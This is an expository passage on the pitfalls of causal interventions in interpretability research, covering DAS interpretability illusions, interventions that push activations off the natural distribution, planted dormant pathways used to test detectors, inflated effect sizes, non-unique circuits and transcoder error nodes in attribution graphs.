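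Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. DAS directions could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This may explain an older puzzle about why model editing, which rewrites a fact by slightly changing one layer's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it could also work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

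### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and raise four main objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

Removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues patch from 5 into 1 using only the part that affects the output, and get 1.8 instead of 5. That is a change of 0.8 instead of 4, or 20% of the original effect.

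This calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length one to strengthen their point, but rescaling weakens it by returning the output to 5. The misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer and whatever survives the removal must lie along it. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the faithful unit keeps. The toy network is too small for either version of this test, and Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there. In GPT-2, each MLP layer outputs 768 numbers, so the surviving parts of two directions can differ.

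Wu and colleagues also think the effect in the MLP is too small to count as finding any structure, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They add that halving a preference may mean very little, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true when the two names are nearly tied, but GPT-2 favours the right name by more than 3 logits on average, so removing 47% of the preference is a substantial shift. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, and that three with effects this large would together change the answer.

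The objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass just by making the model return the other prompt's answer, so passing is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues prefer training on many examples and testing on new ones. The name experiment did this, testing on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

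The deepest disagreement is about whether a network has one correct description. If we rotate the axes of the three-unit network so that one lies along the diagonal, the diagonal looks like a unit that carries the input. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which contains two copies of x and a term that cancels one of them. On this view, GPT-2's MLP carries the name position in two parts that normally cancel, and the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because it would have to hold for every MLP layer between the two groups of heads, and even for a layer with random weights.

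The random-weights result is a good reason to side with Makelov and colleagues when mapping how a network reasons about natural inputs. The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reran the name experiment and got success rates of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position.

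### States the network never enters

The diagonal patch ended at (0, −2), a state that no natural input produces. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that interventions often end in such states, even when every number they copy comes from a real run.

Suppose that the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take one state at the right edge, c + (r, 0), and another at the top, c + (0, r). Copy the first coordinate from the state at the right edge into the state at the top. The result is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

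√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

which is outside the disc. Each coordinate has a normal value, but the two values never occur together.

Grant and colleagues also prove a general version. If patching coordinates from one natural state into another always produces a natural state, the natural states must include every combination of the values their coordinates take. This is because a researcher could build any combination by patching in one coordinate at a time. If the set of natural states is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. If it is a ball, an ellipse or a tilted box, some patches will land outside it. Activations in real networks are unlikely to form a box aligned with the axes, since related properties tend to vary together.

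They then measured the effect of three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, a DAS variant that also learns how many dimensions to patch. In all three, the changed states differed from natural states more than two sets of natural states differed from each other. SAE reconstruction had this effect even without steering. Clamping avoids the shift caused by reconstruction because it keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

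### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A state can leave the natural distribution harmlessly. If an intervention adds a vector v to the state h, and the next weight matrix W gives Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the later layers receive the same numbers as before. A shift is also harmless if the later layers depend only on whether a number is positive or negative, and the shift changes its size but not its sign. Grant and colleagues contrast these harmless shifts with pernicious divergence, which activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

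In one of their examples, a state has four numbers and feeds three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds the three outputs and assigns the state to class A if the total is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. Subtracting the mean of the B states from the mean of the A states gives the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which the researcher adds to each B state to turn it into an A state.

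| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed. In the last row, the new answer comes from unit 1, which a natural A state also uses, while in the row above it comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural state activates. A researcher who recorded only the class would miss this difference.

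Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the changed state back onto the region between the natural A states. If the effect disappears, they take that as a sign that the divergence caused it. In this example, both changed states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two A states, where the total is 0. The projection therefore removes both the effect that used unit 1 and the effect that used unit 3. So an effect can disappear under this test even when it came through a natural pathway.

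Divergence can also cause changes that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C, whose score rises with unit 3 and with a signal from the context. The network still classifies the state that activates unit 3 as an A when the context signal is below 0.75, as the researcher intended, but as a C when the signal is above 0.75. Without the intervention, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 to produce a C (the paper gives 1, but its own weights imply 1.25). A researcher who tested only contexts with a weak signal would miss this change. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend testing a varied set and reporting how far the changed states diverge.

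Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. Any pathway can support the claim that adding a vector makes the network answer A, but only a natural pathway can support the claim that the network normally recognises an A in this way.

### Training patches to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues' remedy changes how DAS learns. For each patched state ĥ, they collect natural states that already have the values the patch is meant to produce, and average them to get a target h_CL. Training then minimises

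L = L_DAS + (ε/2) · (‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − cos(ĥ, h_CL))

where L_DAS is the usual DAS objective, cos is the cosine similarity and ε sets the weight of the new term. On a Llama-based language model, small values of ε made the patched states more natural without reducing the success rate. In a small synthetic task, a version that penalised only the patched dimensions reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while the success rate stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside their training set.

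The penalty shrinks all divergence, harmless or not, and a small remaining shift could still activate a dormant pathway. It also relies on averaging natural examples with the right combination of values. This is a serious limit when switching on inactive features, because the combination of interest may never occur naturally, leaving no examples to average.

### Planting pathways on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows which successes came through a dormant pathway, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding dormant pathways to four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

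a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the rescaled input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes x far enough along u, the unit becomes active and affects the answer. Each modified model had 24 of these units, in one of four arrangements:

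- **Silent:** new units that write directly to the residual stream.
- **Hijack:** the units drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they drive 128 existing neurons, but a limit keeps each neuron within its natural range.

In the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, some individual unit visibly does something it never does naturally. With an in-range pathway, every neuron has a normal value and only the combination is unusual.

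Liu and Chen used two main tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including whole-state patches, differences of means and several forms of DAS, all on the residual stream. After each success in a modified model, they checked whether the answer flipped back with the planted pathway switched off. If it did, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

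### Why distance doesn't reveal the problem

An obvious way to detect these cases is to measure how far the changed state is from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance did worse than chance in every model and arrangement, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, because successes that came from the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine change often needs a larger one.

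Part of this may come from how the pathways were built. They are strong enough that pushing a unit one natural standard deviation past its threshold shifts the preference between the two answers by about 3 logits, a large shift. Naturally occurring dormant pathways might be weaker and need larger pushes, in which case distance from natural states might work better. Even so, the result shows that a changed state can be close to natural states without the answer having come through a natural pathway.

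### Clamping the later neurons

Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while clamping every later neuron to its range. If LD is the difference between the two answers' logits and LD_c is the same difference with the clamps, then

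HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_c)) / median|LD|

with the median taken over natural prompts. HPC is thus the part of the decision that depends on abnormal activity, in units of a typical natural margin. Suppose that the typical margin is 4 logits and that an intervention makes "she" lead by 3. If "he" leads by 1 after clamping, HPC is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. If clamping changes nothing, HPC is 0, so the harmless kind of divergence with Wv = 0 never raises it.

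A second version first projects each layer's activations onto a space fitted to the 30 most similar natural activations, then clamps the result. In principle, this can catch unusual combinations of values as well as unusual single values.

| AUROC on successful interventions | Visible, gender | Visible, agreement | In-range, gender | In-range, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
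| HPC, clamping only | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC, projection then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

Clamping works well on visible pathways, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00, but this is partly a result of the test setup. Clamping a silent unit to its natural range sets it to zero, which is almost the same as switching off the planted pathway. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a sanity check.

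The in-range pathways are a harder and more realistic test. Clamping alone scored at most 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projection helped in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, where it scored 0.73 to 0.85, but on the gender task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. We still have no reliable test for a dormant pathway that works through an unusual combination of normal values.

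The individual scores are also somewhat unstable, so the averages over many configurations are more trustworthy. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC of clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### How readily DAS finds a planted pathway

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the modified models to see whether it would find the model's own mechanism or the planted one. On the gender task with visible pathways, the planted units supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and arrangement. With in-range pathways, they did so in only 6% to 25% of successes.

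The agreement task gave more mixed results with visible pathways. The share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. DAS seems to use whichever pathway is easier, so a high success rate alone can't show that it found the natural one.

They then blocked DAS from using the 32 main directions of variation at the site and the direction it had learned on the unmodified model. This removed most of the genuine gender signal, so DAS should have failed. With visible pathways, it still succeeded on roughly 8% to 26% of gender examples, and at least three quarters of those successes were mainly due to the planted units.

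The spider-to-ant swap is less exposed to this problem, because nobody trained the "ant" vector to make the model answer "6". But even without such training, an intervention that is too strong can produce the right answer through the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had learned on the unmodified models and applied them to the modified ones at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. On the gender task with visible pathways, the planted units supplied most of the decision in 31% to 77% of successes. Training could not have steered the directions toward these pathways, which did not exist when DAS learned the directions. This is a reason to worry about experiments that switch on features at many times their usual activation.

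In a set of GPT-2 gender runs with visible pathways, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when the genuine signal was off limits. DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted units. Liu and Chen have not tried the penalty on the larger models.

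### Models without planted pathways

These experiments show what can happen when a convenient dormant pathway exists, but not how common such pathways are. To investigate that, Liu and Chen applied HPC to the original models on the same two tasks and the name task. They flagged a success as suspect if HPC was above 1, meaning that abnormal activity supplied more than a typical natural margin.

At most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patches, differences of means and DAS were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen. Even when DAS was restricted in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes across the three tasks was suspect. The restriction excluded only the main direction of variation and the previously learned direction. DAS probably still succeeded because the genuine signal extends beyond those directions.

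The results for Qwen were different. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes were suspect when Liu and Chen excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 when they excluded four, or about 30% each time. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these came from interventions at the last token, where whole-state patches and differences of means produced no suspect successes. The suspect successes involved neurons that are active on natural inputs, but the intervention had driven them outside their usual range.

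Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Clamping can trigger self-repair in later layers, which may make a decision look more dependent on the clamped neurons than it was. But the cases are still worth investigating, and they are a reason not to treat the success of a restricted search as evidence that the remaining directions matter.

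The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. HPC also checks only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, it checked only every second layer.

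For the same reasons, the low rates are little evidence against Makelov and colleagues' case in GPT-2. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues already considered safer, rather than on activations inside an MLP. HPC might not have flagged the MLP case anyway. The dormant pathway there feeds into the same name-position signal that the name movers normally read, so everything after that point could look natural. To catch it, a researcher has to examine the layer where she intervened, for example by removing the disconnected part of the direction or patching the whole layer.

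## Does a stronger effect mean a better explanation?

The direction that changes a model's answer most isn't necessarily the one the network uses, although benchmarks often rank methods by the size of this effect. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2's residual stream, copying a single DAS direction removed 141% of the preference for the right name, while copying the whole state, which includes that direction, removed 124%.

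### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz answer this in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Let Δ be the difference between the state that the researcher copies and the state it replaces. Let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the state. To first order, meaning that we ignore curvature, copying the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length one changes it by

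(w · d)(d · Δ)

If we divide the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only when the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

In the toy state (x, y) from the previous section, the output depends only on y, so w = (0, 1). Copying (−2, 0) over (2, 0) gives Δ = (−4, 0).

| What the researcher copies | w · d | d · Δ | Effect on the output |
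|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | 0.71 | −2.83 | −2 |
| Diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | −0.71 | −2.83 | +2 |
| Whole state | | | 0 |

The network itself produces neither the −2 nor the +2. They appear only because the researcher split the change along the diagonals.

An excess can also arise at a site that the network does use. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole state has an effect of 1, and so does the x direction alone. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the state by 0.354 along y, which the input doesn't change. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.207. The direction with the largest effect therefore describes what changed less accurately than the x direction does.

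If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the halfway direction always has the largest effect, and the ratio of its effect to that of the whole state is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1.207 at 45 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. Copying along Δ or w alone has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, and only a mixture of the two has a larger effect.

### What the training objective rewards

The final state at the last position determines the next token, so whole-state patching there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect, T, and measure it as a change in the log odds between two answers.

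They trained DAS at this point in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer even after it exceeds the probability the network would give that answer on the other input. The effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across models.

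Tanyel and Ayvaz then started from the same initial directions but trained with a squared error, which penalises any departure from T. The median result was only 3.0% away from T. This is good evidence that the objective determines the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that the new direction is the right one, since many directions can produce an effect of the same size.

The excess could also arise because the two inputs differ in a second property that pushes the answer in the opposite direction. Some pairs in CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, change the noun along with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess stayed about the same. New examples didn't reliably remove it either. It persisted with new sentence templates in the two-name version of GPT-2's name task, though it often disappeared when the test sentences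 had a different construction.

Qwen2.5-0.5B provides an example from deeper in a network. The researchers give it the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and copy in states from a negative review. Just before the output, copying the DAS direction has an effect of 3.0 T. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole state has an effect of only about 0.1 T, but copying the DAS direction has one of 0.86 T.

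Almost all the excess at "cherished" comes from attention. The learned DAS direction makes the last word attend more to "cherished", which the natural change doesn't do. With the attention patterns held fixed, the direction's effect falls to 0.09 T.

Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the comparison at 18,221 places in six small models, where a place is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the answer although whole-state patching had no detectable effect, but most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 T. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over whole-state patching and left 90% of the whole-state effect.

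Aiming the squared error at the total effect, T, doesn't solve the problem inside the network, because a single place there usually carries only part of T. The effect produced with squared error still exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, compared with 0.11 T for cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead aimed the squared error at each place's own whole-state effect, the result came close to that effect.

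Directions can produce more than the total whole-state effect without being trained. Outside the name task, differences of means produced 0.88 times that effect and average gradients produced 0.93 times, but the directions halfway between them produced 2.11 times. Training with cross-entropy is one way to find such a mixture. These results are somewhat reassuring about swaps that use differences of means, which nobody has trained to have a large effect.

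### Rankings that reward large effects

CausalGym's published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the token positions of the two inputs, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they fixed this, the scores for differences of means and linear probes rose to about the level of whole-state patching, while DAS still scored above that level on all 19 tasks. In their reconstruction of the benchmark on six models, this excess over whole-state patching accounted for DAS's entire lead. The lead is therefore poor evidence that DAS finds better directions.

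The published result for a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B was less clear when repeated. The direction had originally scored 109.8% at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. The repeat gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, so the direction may not score higher than the whole state. The route through the network that CausalGym had inferred for one grammar task also held up.

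Counting correct answers instead of measuring log odds can hide an excess over T. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded T, both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Because some sites matter only in combination, also measure what the site adds when another part of the sentence is patched too, and use the larger value.
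2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the intervention with attention held fixed. These are their results for the movie review, in multiples of T:

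| Place | Whole-state reference | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Just before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The check is easy to run and worth doing, but it tests the size of an effect, not whether the direction is correct. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, the misleading diagonal changes the output by exactly as much as the whole state does, so it would pass. Their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole state, so it would fail, although there is independent evidence that it is faithful. The rest of a state may also reduce a direction's effect because it contains components that really do counteract it, like those that Ahmad and colleagues found.

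Whole-state patching is also a poor reference when a researcher wants to change only one of the things a state holds. In the earlier example of the spider's legs and the ant's colour, copying the whole state may bring over the question about colour along with the ant. Changing only the animal could then produce "6" where whole-state patching fails, and the larger effect would count in favour of the narrower change. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested patching, not steering, and their additive argument doesn't extend to SAE features, which overlap.

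### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

DAS is restricted to linear directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without this restriction. The researcher passes a state h through any invertible function φ, replaces some of the numbers in φ(h) with their values from another run, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹, then counts how often the network's answer matches the prediction of a proposed algorithm.

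Sutter and colleagues proved that some φ gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network, if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

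Under the second condition, a state completely identifies its input, so φ can compute any intermediate value the algorithm needs. Under the third, a state exists for any answer the algorithm predicts. φ itself can therefore carry out the algorithm, so a perfect match is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

This has happened in experiments. Sutter and colleagues tried to align Pythia models with an algorithm that solves the name task by first working out the order of the names. With a flexible φ, the match was perfect even in models with random weights. It was also high in trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task and so don't meet the fifth condition.

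But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable φ exists, and training may not find it. On a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that starts by copying the first object. The algorithm's match stayed at about 50% with every kind of map they tried.

### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and the same experiments offer some support for this. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer φ gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, while the match for a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, as we would expect if training the map inflates effects.

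*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: giving each variable in the algorithm a separate part of the network, penalising explanations that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once, as in the truth tables for AND and OR. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

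Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The random-weights test would expose the flexible φ, but it is less useful against inflated effects in a trained network because it doesn't measure what that network does at a particular site.

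### Demanding predictions about new inputs

A map that computes the algorithm itself may fail on inputs unlike its training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the match fell sharply.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases its reply on generalisation. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some φ can align with it, but holds that few of them explain it well. Its example is a child who sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. If she compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces she practised on. An explanation fitted only to the practised objects does not predict this. The paper recommends looking for variables in a form that the network itself uses, because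 a contrived encoding is unlikely to work on new inputs.

There is some evidence that features with a causal role help predict a model's behavior. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether models would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to build the predictor. They did this either by checking whether the model had represented the key variables or by using the values of those variables. Both methods predicted better than features chosen without regard to their causal role.

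Testing a map on new examples is a good way to detect whether it has memorised its training examples, but it is less good at detecting inflated effects. A direction that pushes every training answer too far can also push new answers too far.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

A researcher who fixes the rules in advance may still find more than one explanation that satisfies them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. When they started from two proposed algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect alignments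 between the algorithms and the network, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. This is probably partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

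Larger models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the name task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised overlap with circuits they had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every answer right but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the pair. Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit found over twenty searches.

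Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the full model may not rely on a circuit that works alone. The 11 shared connections were also enough by themselves to produce over 90% of the right answers, which suggests more of a common core than the 4.1% overlap does.

Even a circuit of only three connections got 86.7% right. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head and then to the output. The head appears to be the one studied in *Copy Suppression*, which lowers the scores of words that have already appeared. With its other inputs removed, it can't attend to one name over the other, so it may lower the repeated name's score more because that name occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer in a different way from the name movers in the full model.

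The choice of objective also affects how much circuits overlap. Using another search method, Chen, Jin and colleagues compared rewarding only the right name with rewarding a match to the model's whole distribution over next words. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% with the narrower objective and 34% with the broader one. Fewer alternative explanations remain when a circuit must reproduce more of the network's behaviour.

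Two circuits that look different may perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying sequences, varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but each generally worked on the words used to extract the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests can detect a difference, as they did in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

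*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of a single task and found that each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Shared parts are not reliable evidence of a shared mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task. Running each of two circuits on the other's inputs is therefore more informative than counting the connections they share.

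Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. But a researcher who wants to know how the network reasons still has to choose between, for example, an explanation in which it works out the state before the capital and one in which it doesn't. Neither a larger effect on the answer nor a perfect score on the examples that both explanations were built to fit can show which one is correct.

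## How does the choice of dictionary distort the map?

A map's nodes come from a dictionary of features, so the map can mislead even when the intervention is moderate in strength, acts through a natural pathway and holds up on new inputs. The map leaves out any step in the network's reasoning that the dictionary has no feature for. If the dictionary has a dozen features for one step, the map may show a different few of them on every prompt.

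### Error nodes

Error nodes in an attribution graph represent the transcoder's mistakes. They have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to an error node can't trace it any further.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for an Office macro that searches for passwords, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active where its answer began. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request. A transcoder is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data. This is a problem because disguised requests are among the prompts that people most want to understand.

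Reconstruction errors are also substantial on ordinary text, averaging 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder. These errors compound along a path. If features and prompt tokens supply 80% of every node's input, they explain 64% of a two-step path (0.8²) and 41% of a four-step path. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this problem because their paths are shorter. On one prompt, features and tokens supplied about 80% of the important inputs with a cross-layer transcoder and 78% with a separate transcoder for each layer. But the share of the answer that traced all the way back to the prompt was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with the separate ones.

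Removing the error terms severely disrupts the model, as Shi and colleagues point out, so the named features depend on those terms. Training the transcoders to match the model's output more closely may not help. Researchers tried this on GPT-2 in a joint review by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The mismatch in next-word predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of the answer traced back to the prompt also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

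### Frozen attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The attribution graph traces this answer back to the token "B" and to a feature for the tokens that follow "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model selected 1945, because attention heads do that and the graph holds their patterns fixed.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover such cases. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a score,

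score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that reads, x_k is the stream at the position it might read from, and W_QK is a fixed matrix. If we write both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the coefficient and direction of a feature at the reading position, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the other position. The pairs of features with the largest terms are the ones that led the head to attend to the other position.

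On the question about the war, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens for 1945. They tended to attend to these features somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features on option B and switching them on at option A or C, and the changes in the model's answer supported their account. An ordinary attribution graph would never have suggested this experiment with inactive features.

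The number of possible routes through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. This makes links through the MLP layers nonlinear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also breaks down the attention score for each position separately, although a head's attention to one position depends on the scores of the others too. A researcher still has to inspect the other positions by hand to find out why the head ignored them.

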